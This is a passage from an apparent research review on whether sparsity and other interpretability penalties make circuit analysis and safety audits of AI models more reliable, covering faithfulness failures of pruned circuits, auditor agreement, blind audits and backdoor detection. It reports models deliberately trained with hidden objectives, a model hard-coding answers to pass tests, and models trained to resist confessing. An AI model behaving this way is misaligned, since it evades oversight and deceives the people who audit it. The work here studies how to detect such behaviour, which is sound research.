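| 25% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.36 means that two models share about five of their top ten groups, and 0.55 means about seven. Moderate sparsity seems to make circuits more alike, but the increase in overlap nearly disappears at 90% sparsity, and the groups are so broad that two models can have one in common without sharing any neurons.

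Chance may also explain part of the rise. Sheng and Fu give no random baseline for these comparisons, but they do for another test, which extracted circuits twice from the same model. In that test, randomly picked groups had an overlap of about 0.6 in the dense model and 0.75–0.77 in the model with 75% of its weights at zero. A sparse circuit seems to have fewer groups to choose from, so two random selections overlap more.

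The results for attention heads look better but are less reliable. Measured overlap between seeds rose from 0.56 in dense models to 0.95 in the sparsest ones. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by the heads' order in the model, which makes any two models look alike. When Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with a 75% sparse one, breaking ties at random instead reduced the overlap from 0.67 to 0.03. The figures for different seeds also use order to break ties, so they are not good evidence that sparsity puts a computation in the same heads.

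In that comparison, the dense and sparse models' connection groups overlapped by 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random selection weighted by importance. Studying a separately trained sparse model may therefore reveal little about where a dense model computes something, even if both learn the same task. Bridges might help, since they train the two models to correspond.

The effect could still be stronger at extreme sparsity. The sparsest models in Sheng and Fu kept 10% of their weights, while those in Gao and colleagues kept about 0.1%. Gao and colleagues did find that sparse and dense models tend to have trouble with the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different seeds. But very different circuits could produce this similarity in behaviour.

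Korznikov and colleagues, who studied TopK activations, trained all 35 of their models from the same seed, so their results can't show whether the neuron for loud noises would appear in a run with a different seed. Sparse autoencoders often use the same rule, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that many of their features reappear with a new seed but a considerable number do not. It suggests that the fixed limit on active features is the main cause. Autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights had far fewer stable features, yet they could still score highly on an automated test similar to AutoInterp. This means a convincing description of a neuron doesn't show that the neuron would appear again in another model.

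## Replications that test whether the tidy circuits are real

Gao and colleagues compared models by the size of the smallest circuit that does a task well enough. This helps an auditor only if the full model does the task the same way the circuit does. In February 2026, Drori repeated the experiment on English stories instead of Python code and checked whether it does.

### Smaller circuits on simple stories

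Drori trained two-layer transformers on a collection of simple stories. One model was dense, with 1.4 million weights. The other three had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights, and the sparsest kept 1 weight in 500. There were three tasks:

- *Pronouns:* continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
- *Names:* continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", where the pronoun has to match the first name.
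- *Questions:* end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

The main finding mostly replicated. On pronouns and names, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On questions, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted edges, so the result is not just due to sparse models having fewer edges. However, the models had different numbers of nonzero weights, which makes the comparison less exact.

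Drori also changed the ablation method in the replication, setting excluded nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits. A researcher who replied to the post had generally found the opposite. Drori later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as matching pronouns.

### Four tests of faithfulness

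In one test, Drori replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense task in which the right next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. For example, "when rita went to the woods," had to continue with "when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with an accuracy above 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Circuit size does differ between the two tasks, but only by a factor of three. An auditor who finds a 30-node circuit for an unfamiliar behaviour cannot tell from its size whether the model contains that mechanism.

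The search succeeds partly because it has so many sets of nodes to choose from. A model with 10,000 nodes, for example, has about 10⁸⁷ sets of 30. This also limits what a comparison with random circuits can show. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. That rules out pure chance, but the nonsense circuit would probably pass this test too. A fairer control runs the search on a task that the model never learned.

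Another test compared attention patterns in the full model and the pruned circuit. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name, a natural way to choose a pronoun. The pruned circuit contained this head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. An auditor who studied this circuit would miss how the full model finds the name.

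Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. In the question circuit, one node was negative on questions and near zero elsewhere, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. In a name circuit, one node signalled the first person's gender at the final token, but it did not do so in the full model. In a milder example, a node was negative on female names in the circuit and positive on male names in the full model, so it distinguished the genders in both.

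The last test is the most relevant to audits. Drori pruned the model for the name task using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. On these prompts, matching the first name's gender gives the same answer as choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. For "when rita was at the house, mia hugged", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him".

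The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs met the loss target. Many of the circuits from these runs assigned almost no probability to the right pronoun on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the second rule.

Dense models often have several valid circuits for one task, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuit non-uniqueness. The problem is worse here because many of the circuits give wrong predictions about the model. The model's drop from 89% to 81% suggests that the second rule may also influence it slightly. If so, pruning found a real but minor mechanism and left out the main one. An auditor could make the same mistake if every dangerous request in the prompt set also looked like a safety test.

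### Errors that cancel

A circuit can pass the usual tests of necessity and sufficiency and still leave out important components. Suppose that component A adds 2 to the score for the right answer, B adds 6 and C subtracts 6:

| Components left on | Score for the right answer |
|---|---|
| A, B and C (full model) | 2 |
| A | 2 |
| B and C | 0 |
| A and B | 8 |
| A and C | −4 |

A alone scores 2, the same as the full model, so its sufficiency is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. Ablating only A lowers the score to 0, so its necessity is 1 − 0 ÷ 2 = 1. Both results are perfect, yet ablating only B makes the model prefer the wrong answer. If B is inactive on an unusual prompt while C stays active, the model will fail, and an auditor who knows only about A will not expect the failure.

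Gao and colleagues argued that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because it should harm performance much more often than it helps. This is reasonable for an ablation chosen at random, but pruning tests many ablations and keeps the ones that work, so it can find the exceptions that help.

The same problem could affect other circuits. Arora and colleagues also used mean ablation to test their circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama, but they chose the neurons by estimated influence and did not optimise the circuit's output directly. Drori expects circuits chosen this way to be more faithful, for roughly this reason, but calls for someone to check.

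The form of ablation can reverse a result. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, describes a circuit for refusing harmful requests. When substitute activations were patched into the rest of the model, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless prompts. When the rest was ablated outright, the same circuit pushed the model towards compliance, and the refusal score fell below the level for harmless prompts. A score limited to the range 0 to 1 would have been zero, hiding the reversal. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways ablation experiments differ and finds that scores depend heavily on these choices.

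### Weak signals that normalisation amplifies

Normalisation can also make a pruned circuit look complete. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, the first of which favours the right answer, and the final normalisation always rescales the stream to length 10. In the full model, six nodes each add 1 to the first coordinate, and other components add 8 to the second. The stream is (6, 8), which already has length 10, so the signal for the right answer stays at 6.

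If we keep one of the six nodes and set everything else to zero, the stream is (1, 0), and normalisation scales it up to (10, 0). That one node then gives a stronger signal than the full model, although it supplied only a sixth of the full model's signal. Gao and colleagues also rescaled their circuits' final outputs, which could amplify a weak signal in a similar way.

Drori found that pruning did shrink the residual stream before the final normalisation. Drori then fixed the normalisation scales at their full-model values, which would keep the signal in the example at 1, and the circuits became much larger at the same loss.

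Fixing the scales did not reliably make the circuits faithful. On same-gender prompts, circuits from one sparse model did better with fixed scales, but those from a smaller sparse model did worse. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so lucky or unlucky settings might explain the difference.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a related test on image classifiers that researchers made sparse after training. When the researchers limited how much normalisation could amplify the remaining signal, the sparse models' circuits took up a slightly larger share of the nodes than the dense model's. In one classifier with 70% of its weights removed, the increase was 1.5 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers chose which weights to remove. The dense model's circuits ranged from 7.5% to 20.6% of its nodes as the researchers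 varied the penalty on circuit size, so a single figure can't capture how large a circuit is.

This shows that a network can have far fewer weights without having more compact circuits. It does not contradict Gao and colleagues, whose models adapted to sparsity during training.

### Is pruning or sparse training at fault?

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. Some evidence for sparse training does not depend on pruned circuits behaving like the model. The bracket-counting circuit led to correct predictions about the unpruned model. The single-weight tests by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also favoured sparse models, and they leave much less room for errors to cancel. But neither result shows that sparse models have smaller *faithful* circuits, the claim that pruning was meant to support.

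Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fall short of *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test. It requires that activations that supposedly mean the same thing be interchangeable, and that the circuit work equally well when a supposedly irrelevant component takes any value it has on ordinary text, not just its average. In early experiments, the team found the second requirement alone much harder to meet than mean ablation.

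They did not use activations from matched prompts because, in the task about a variable's type, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Copying activations from one prompt to the other leaves the name unchanged, so the test misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Averages over ordinary text do remove the name, so the circuit has to include that part.

Gao and colleagues do not appear to have published a detailed answer to Drori. In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they still describe the circuits as validated with "considerable rigor".

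A reply to Drori's post proposes ablating random subsets of the excluded nodes, or searching for the subset that does the most damage, instead of ablating all of them at once. In the example with three components, the search would ablate B and leave C on. The score would fall to −4, and the tester would reject A as a complete explanation. The reply adds that the search should use one subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit random noise and reject faithful circuits too.

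Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this idea into a method for explaining dense models. They split each weight matrix into many simple rank-one parts that add up to the original. Training favours splits in which only a few parts matter for any given input. It also pushes the model to preserve its output when the other parts are removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to disrupt it.

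They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the parts had recognisable functions, and the team used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The method is an alternative to sparse training that doesn't change how developers train the model. The parts in attention layers typically spanned several heads. This complicates the idea of placement, because a report that names one head may describe only a fraction of a mechanism.

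### Explanations that skip a step

A sparsity penalty on the auditor's tool, rather than on the model, can also distort an explanation. A *cross-layer transcoder* is a single transcoder that covers all of a model's MLP blocks. Each feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this tool on a small network with hand-set weights.

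The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but with no active features in the second layer. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table, and four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is true. The explanation therefore leaves out the network's second step, even though ablating the second-layer neuron destroys the answer.

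The penalty favours this shortcut because an active feature can contribute to more layers while adding little to the penalty. Suppose a feature has an output vector of length 1 for each of four layers. A common penalty uses the combined length of these vectors, √4 = 2, whereas four separate features with one such vector each would add 4.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Transcoders that each covered a single layer had a similar number in every layer.

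The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" in a standard software licence. The single-layer transcoders revealed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on an invented licence. The cross-layer circuit looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the cross-layer explanation could be right.

One commenter argued that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs. The researchers replied that two different methods can give the same output for every input. Wrong predictions are probably the greater danger in an audit, but auditors cannot test every input, so they also need to know the network's steps. A tool that moves later steps into the first layer could also make it look as though a training penalty had emptied the later layers.

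### Connections that do no useful work

Because of superposition, an auditor can't reliably avoid these problems by following a dense model's connections directly. Suppose three features share two neurons as directions 120 degrees apart, as in the first section. If a later component responds to one feature with a weight of 6, it also responds to the other two with a weight of −3, because cos 120° = −0.5. The two −3 connections are examples of *interference weights*, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

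In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found clear examples of interference weights in a one-layer transformer. They calculated the direct effects of tokens, positions and features on each other and on the output, which expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Turner and Wu had also supervised Drori's project.

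The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token. That continuation never occurs in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It persists because other contributions usually outweigh it. An auditor who looked only at the largest weights would mistake it for an important part of the model.

The team ranked the weights by how much each one changes the model's output. Removing the 70% with the smallest effect raised the loss by only 0.01. But nearly half of the weights in a random sample improved predictions at least slightly on average. Tens of millions of weights would therefore still need an explanation, even in this tiny model. The team suspects that a better set of features would help more than a better ranking.

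Weight-sparse training has an advantage here because a weight of exactly zero cannot interfere with anything. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a note about the sparse-model project, gives this as the method's main attraction. The argument does not depend on pruning, but it is weaker for the nonzero weights, most of which still lack a short explanation.

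### What a circuit should pass before its size counts

Small size makes a circuit easier to check, but it is evidence of a simple mechanism only if the circuit is faithful. The failures above suggest five checks:

1. Run the same search on a nonsense task, and see whether the real task needs a much smaller circuit.
2. Fix the normalisation scales at the full model's values, then ablate the excluded components in random and deliberately damaging combinations.
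3. Compare the circuit's activations and attention patterns with those of the full model.
4. Repeat the search from different random starts, and test the circuits on prompts where rival rules disagree.
5. Use the circuit to predict a new failure, and look for that failure in the unmodified model.

The bracket-counting circuit passed the fifth check, but no circuit from a weight-sparse model appears to have passed all five. Deciding how strict the checks should be is also difficult. Drori suggests that causal scrubbing may be too demanding, and tried a simpler measure, the share of the model's 20 most important nodes that a circuit includes. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes had no recognisable meaning and may only keep activations in their normal range. A useful explanation might reasonably leave them out.

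Replications also need to apply the same checks to sparse and dense models before comparing their circuits. Gao and colleagues found the 16-fold difference using the original pruning method. Stricter tests would probably enlarge the circuits in both kinds of model, and the advantage of sparse training depends on which circuits grow more.

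## Audit studies: does a fixed form make findings more reliable?

To test directly whether a training penalty helps audits, researchers could give auditors two matching models, one trained with the penalty and one without, and compare the findings. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so the central claim that these penalties help safety audits is untested. The available evidence is indirect and comes from audits of ordinary models and from experiments that changed something other than a penalty.

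### Four measures of reliability

*Agreement between auditors* is the share of pairs of auditors who reach the same conclusion about one model. This share can be high by chance. If two auditors each call 90% of models safe at random, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of models. A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

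It is 0 for these two auditors and 1 for perfect agreement.

*Agreement between seeds* is the similarity between two models' findings, averaged over all pairs of models trained from different seeds. Barez and colleagues give this formula for repeated runs of an interpretability method, but it works equally well for retrained models.

*Prediction on new inputs* measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. Barez and colleagues calculate it as the share of correct predictions with the explanation minus the share without it.

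*Detection rate* is the share of planted behaviours that auditors find within a fixed time or budget. Researchers train these behaviours into the models, so they know what auditors should find. They also need models with nothing planted, to count false alarms.

An audit can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, auditors who all use the same flawed tool may agree perfectly but find nothing.

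### Thousands of defensible analyses of one model

Mahale measured agreement between auditors by treating each combination of analysis settings as a separate auditor. Mahale used each combination to search GPT-2 small for the circuit that completes the Mary-and-John sentences, which He and colleagues also used. The seven settings included the ablation method, the score for judging a circuit and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published software, and Mahale fixed the plan and the pass marks before the main run.

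A short program then turned each circuit into a statement that a developer might file with a regulator. Each statement recorded which part of the network dominates (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit has few, some or many components. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the total, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The next, with 28.5%, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers. Making everyone use the same settings helped only partly:

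| What all the auditors share | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Only the model and task | 73.2% |
| The sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The method of ablation | 70.1% |
| The score for judging a circuit | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit, with statements that name only the layers | 27.1% |

For comparison, random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time under the conditions in the last row.

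Mahale proposes a rule for evidence of this kind. The developer lists every analysis that a competent auditor could defend, runs them all and reports how often the most common statement appears. A regulator that tolerates 10% disagreement would accept the statement only if its share is at least 90%. The regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct. The GPT-2 evidence fails even at a tolerance of 20%. Mahale also wrote simpler statements for people affected by an automated decision, who have a separate right to an explanation under the European Union's AI Act. Those statements also fail at 20%. The simplest had only two versions, and 39.5% of pairs still disagreed.

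The study probably overstates how much careful auditors would disagree. About a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. Circuits of that size were right on about 51% of prompts, close to guessing between the two names, so a careful auditor would reject them. But circuits with 2,000 connections still led to different statements 57% of the time. The study covers one model and one task, and its seeds changed only the prompts, so it does not measure agreement between retrained models.

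High agreement can also be uninformative. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, because they have connections to every component.

A penalty that made circuits easier to identify should raise the share of the most common statement. Someone could test this without human auditors by running Mahale's analyses on a pair of small models, one trained with the penalty and one without.

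### What access to internals added in blind audits

In a blind audit, the auditors don't know which behaviour the researchers planted. The best-known example is a 2025 game in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. The same auditors cannot repeat the game once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed.

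Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they made four models. Two learned it from documents that describe it and two from conversations that demonstrate it. Within each pair, one model received stronger training against confessing. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation it could generate up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if at least one guess was correct.

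With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best results came from black-box tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts, and the most effective of these reached 58.0%. The five white-box tools gave much less:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average change from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
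| Conversations | Weaker | About 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

White-box tools sometimes helped the agent a lot. In one model whose answers were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools.

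More information could also distract the agent. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered model often reported faults it did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

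A penalty that made activations cleaner might reduce the false leads, but it would not help an auditor guess the right hypothesis from good evidence. These results are also limited as evidence about placement, because all five white-box tools work on activations and none searches for circuits. Knowing in advance where a computation sits would not have helped the agent much. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might use the same tools better.

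### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested white-box tools on natural behaviours. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misread a short function with parameters called "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. When the team renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

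The team collected many such experiments and asked other AI models to predict their results. Each predictor received the original conversation and a proposed edit, and had to estimate whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools that describe the target model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

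The relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour usually both appeared in the tools' output, but the link between them hardly ever did. For the tool that describes activations in sentences, the output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that recovering causes may require access to weights or circuits. A training penalty might help with that, but they did not test one. They also excluded tools that change activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

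### One behaviour, several ways to train it in

The case for penalties assumes that training can make a behaviour easier to find inside a model without changing the behaviour itself. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

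White-box tools still revealed the behaviour much more easily in some models than in others. An AI investigator using a tool that answers questions about activations identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average. It did so 10.8% of the time when the team had mixed the behaviour into the model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards. Shuffling the training data made little difference, although the team checked this for only one behaviour.

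None of the seven methods was a regularizer, so the study doesn't show whether a penalty would make behaviours easier or harder to find. Its results do show that researchers testing a penalty should plant behaviours in several ways. The ranking of the methods also changed between behaviours and between the two base models, so a result for one behaviour in one model may not hold for others.

### Sorted weights and hidden backdoors

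The closest evidence on fixing a network's form comes from research on detecting *backdoors*, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the weights of many models, some clean and some with backdoors, and tested it on other models.

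To remove the effect of neuron order, Huster and colleagues sorted the values in each weight matrix from smallest to largest. The table shows the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Network and images | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
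| ResNet, photographs in 10 classes | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, photographs in 100 classes | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street scenes | Shared pretrained model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Shared pretrained model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | Shared pretrained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped the classifier judge three of the four networks with random starting weights, two of which it could not judge at all without sorting. It made the classifier worse at judging the networks that began from a shared pretrained model. Huster and colleagues suggest that those networks already represent concepts in a common way, so sorting destroys useful information about position.

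This supports the idea that a common form makes automated checks more reliable. It also weakens the case for a penalty, since sorting happens after training and a shared starting point aligns the neurons anyway. A penalty might still help, because sorting the weights loses track of which weight belongs to which neuron, and a penalty that gave neurons the same order in every model would keep that information. Brain-inspired modular training comes closest to such a penalty, but its networks varied visibly between seeds.

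Huster and colleagues also suggest, with relevance to sparsity, that a model with much more capacity than its task needs has more room to hide a backdoor, so limiting spare capacity might make tampering easier to see. They did not test this. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that, in a US government research programme, detection from weights became less accurate as models grew, although other differences between the models may explain part of this. They also warn that pruning can change weights in ways that look like a backdoor or obscure one. A detector that works on ordinary models would therefore need new tests on sparse ones.

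Training these classifiers usually requires about 50 example models with known backdoors. The classifiers estimate whether a model has a backdoor but don't show what the backdoor does.

### How strong is the indirect evidence?

| Measure | Closest evidence about a penalty | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between auditors | Small networks had fewer valid explanations when they had more to compute (Méloux and colleagues) | Very weak, because no penalty was involved |
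| Agreement between seeds | Attention heads matched better with weight decay (Bali and colleagues) | Moderate for attention patterns, weak for circuits |
| Prediction on new inputs | The bracket-counting circuit in a sparse model predicted two failures (Gao and colleagues) | Weak, because it is one hand-picked circuit |
| Detection rate | Sorting weights after training exposed more backdoors (Huster and colleagues) | Good for sorting, very weak for penalties |

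Automated searches found smaller circuits in networks with brain-inspired modular training, but the table omits this result because circuit size doesn't measure reliability.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A decisive experiment would train a pair of models for each of several seeds. Both models in a pair would start from the same weights and train on the same data in the same order, but only one would have the penalty. The penalised model may be less capable, which could itself make a behaviour easier or harder to find, so the researchers should also compare it with an unpenalised model that has the same prediction loss.

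Researchers would plant the same behaviour in both models of a pair, check that both show it equally often, and leave some pairs without a planted behaviour. Auditors would receive models at random, with a fixed budget and no information about the behaviour. Auditors might recognise a sparse model from its weights, so the people who score their reports should not know which kind of model each report describes. No auditor should examine both models of a pair, since the answer for one would reveal the answer for the other.

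Half of the auditors should have black-box access only. If they also do better on the penalised models, the penalty has probably changed the models' behaviour rather than made their internals easier to understand. A larger gain from white-box access in penalised models than in ordinary ones would suggest that the penalty does make the internals easier to understand. Some auditors of ordinary models should also get low-effort alternatives, such as sorted weights and repeated circuit searches, because a penalty has to do better than those.

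Researchers could also test placement directly by giving auditors a correct report on a model trained from one seed and asking them to look for the same behaviour in a model trained from another. If the penalty fixes where the behaviour is computed, the report should save auditors more time with penalised models than with ordinary ones.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose auditors find 50% of planted behaviours in ordinary models and 75% in penalised ones. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent audits in each group is about

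(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.75 − 0.5)² ≈ 55.

Smaller effects take far more audits to detect. By the same formula, detecting an improvement from 40.2% to 46.9%, the best average gain from white-box tools in AuditBench, would take roughly 850 audits per group. Testing whether white-box access helps more with one kind of model than the other takes four groups instead of two, and about twice as many audits per group as a simple comparison.

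Auditing the same model repeatedly does not solve the problem, because some models are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. In AuditBench, the agent with chat alone found one behaviour in 60 of 64 investigations and another in 17 of 64. If each model receives m audits and the correlation between their results is ρ, the required number of audits grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For the difference between 50% and 75%, each group then needs this many models:

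| Audits per model | Models needed if ρ = 0.2 | Models needed if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 |
| 4 | 22 | 35 |
| 16 | 14 | 30 |

With 16 audits per model and a correlation of 0.5, each group needs 480 audits, which provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. Comparing results within pairs should somewhat reduce the number of audits needed, because both models in a pair have the same behaviour. But models that share a behaviour or a seed are not fully independent either, so the experiment needs many different behaviours.

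Training the models would be harder than auditing them, since AI agents could carry out hundreds of audits. AuditBench fine-tuned one existing model 56 times, but most of these penalties act throughout training. A practical compromise would be to train a few pairs of small models from scratch and plant many behaviours in copies of each. With so few pairs, the results would give little evidence about how findings vary between random seeds. Szablewski and colleagues also give reason to doubt that behaviours added after training resemble those that arise naturally.

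### Tidiness without openness

The main objection to these penalties is that they act on how a network looks, so training may satisfy them without making the network easier to understand. This seems to have happened with Filan and colleagues' cluster penalty. Similarly, many of Drori's pruned circuits were small but unfaithful.

Scores for explanations have the same weakness. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that two common scores can rise without any change in the model's predictions or in the explanations. Barez and colleagues warn that the field tends to reward persuasive explanations over ones that match the model. A neat diagram may make an auditor more confident but no more accurate.

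Karvonen and colleagues found a related problem when they trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong.

The objection is right that circuit size, modularity scores and clear diagrams can't show that a penalty helps auditors, because they measure much the same thing that the penalty optimises. But the penalty isn't necessarily cosmetic. Removing a connection rules it out on every input, including those the auditor never tries, so the auditor has less to consider. Tests that play no part in training, such as predicting the network's behaviour on new inputs and detecting planted behaviours, are needed to show whether this makes the rest of the network easier to understand.

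The proposed experiment could also measure false confidence. Before learning the answer, each auditor would estimate the probability that the model has a hidden behaviour. If auditors of penalised models were more confident but no more accurate, the penalty would have made audits worse, because a developer or regulator might allow the release of a dangerous model because of that confidence.

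## Measured costs in loss, compute and speed

Even a penalty that made audits more reliable would be impractical if it raised loss or compute too much. Some studies train two otherwise identical models, with and without the penalty, and report the difference in prediction loss. Others report how much more compute the constrained model needs to reach the same loss. Comparing these figures requires knowing what each study held constant.

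Weight decay at its usual strength leaves loss, compute and speed unchanged from current practice, since developers already use it. The measurements for brain-inspired modular training come from networks too small to be a guide to larger ones. Other methods have been measured on language models, and three of these aim to reduce the added loss, compute and slowdown. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) puts a sparse bottleneck in front of every MLP block. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of labelled concepts just before the model's output. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves training unchanged and rewrites a finished model's weights in sparse form.

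| Method | Language models tested | Reported cost | Held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute, in training and in use | Capability |
| TopoLM | About the size of GPT-2 small | Loss of 3.075 instead of 2.966 | Architecture, data, settings and stopping rule |
| TopoNets | 125 million parameters | 1–2% overhead; grammar scores equal to the baseline or close to it | Architecture and data |
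| TopK activations | 5 layers, children's stories | 8 times as many MLP neurons | Loss, data and training steps |
| Parity bottlenecks | 205 million and 1.3 billion parameters | About 8–19 times the training time | Loss (within 1%), architecture and hardware |
| Concept layer | Up to 8 billion parameters | A small shift in the scaling curve | Architecture and data |
| Sparse weight decomposition | Up to 27 billion parameters (one matrix) | No new pretraining | Accuracy of the replacement, when compared with similar tools |

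### Why weight-sparse models cost so much

The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times comes from Gao and colleagues, and much of that factor is due to hardware. Graphics processors have special units for multiplying large blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The nonzero weights in a weight-sparse model are scattered irregularly, so the chip must either multiply whole blocks that are almost entirely zeros or pick out the nonzero weights and process them on the slower units.

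The slower units run at about a sixteenth of the speed. Even if finding the nonzero weights took no time, they would finish sooner only by skipping more than 94% of the multiplications. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the slower units were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Their sparsest models, with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, are well below that level, so special software could speed them up when they are in use.

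Training is harder to speed up. A weight at zero can become nonzero again, so training requires a gradient for every weight, and calculating these gradients means multiplying two dense matrices. AdamW also stores two running averages for every weight, so a model with a billion weights requires two billion averages even if only a million of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important averages, but this made training worse.

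Many neurons also die, meaning they stop activating and the compute used on them is wasted. To prevent this, the team forced every neuron to keep at least four nonzero weights. This raised the loss, and many neurons died anyway.

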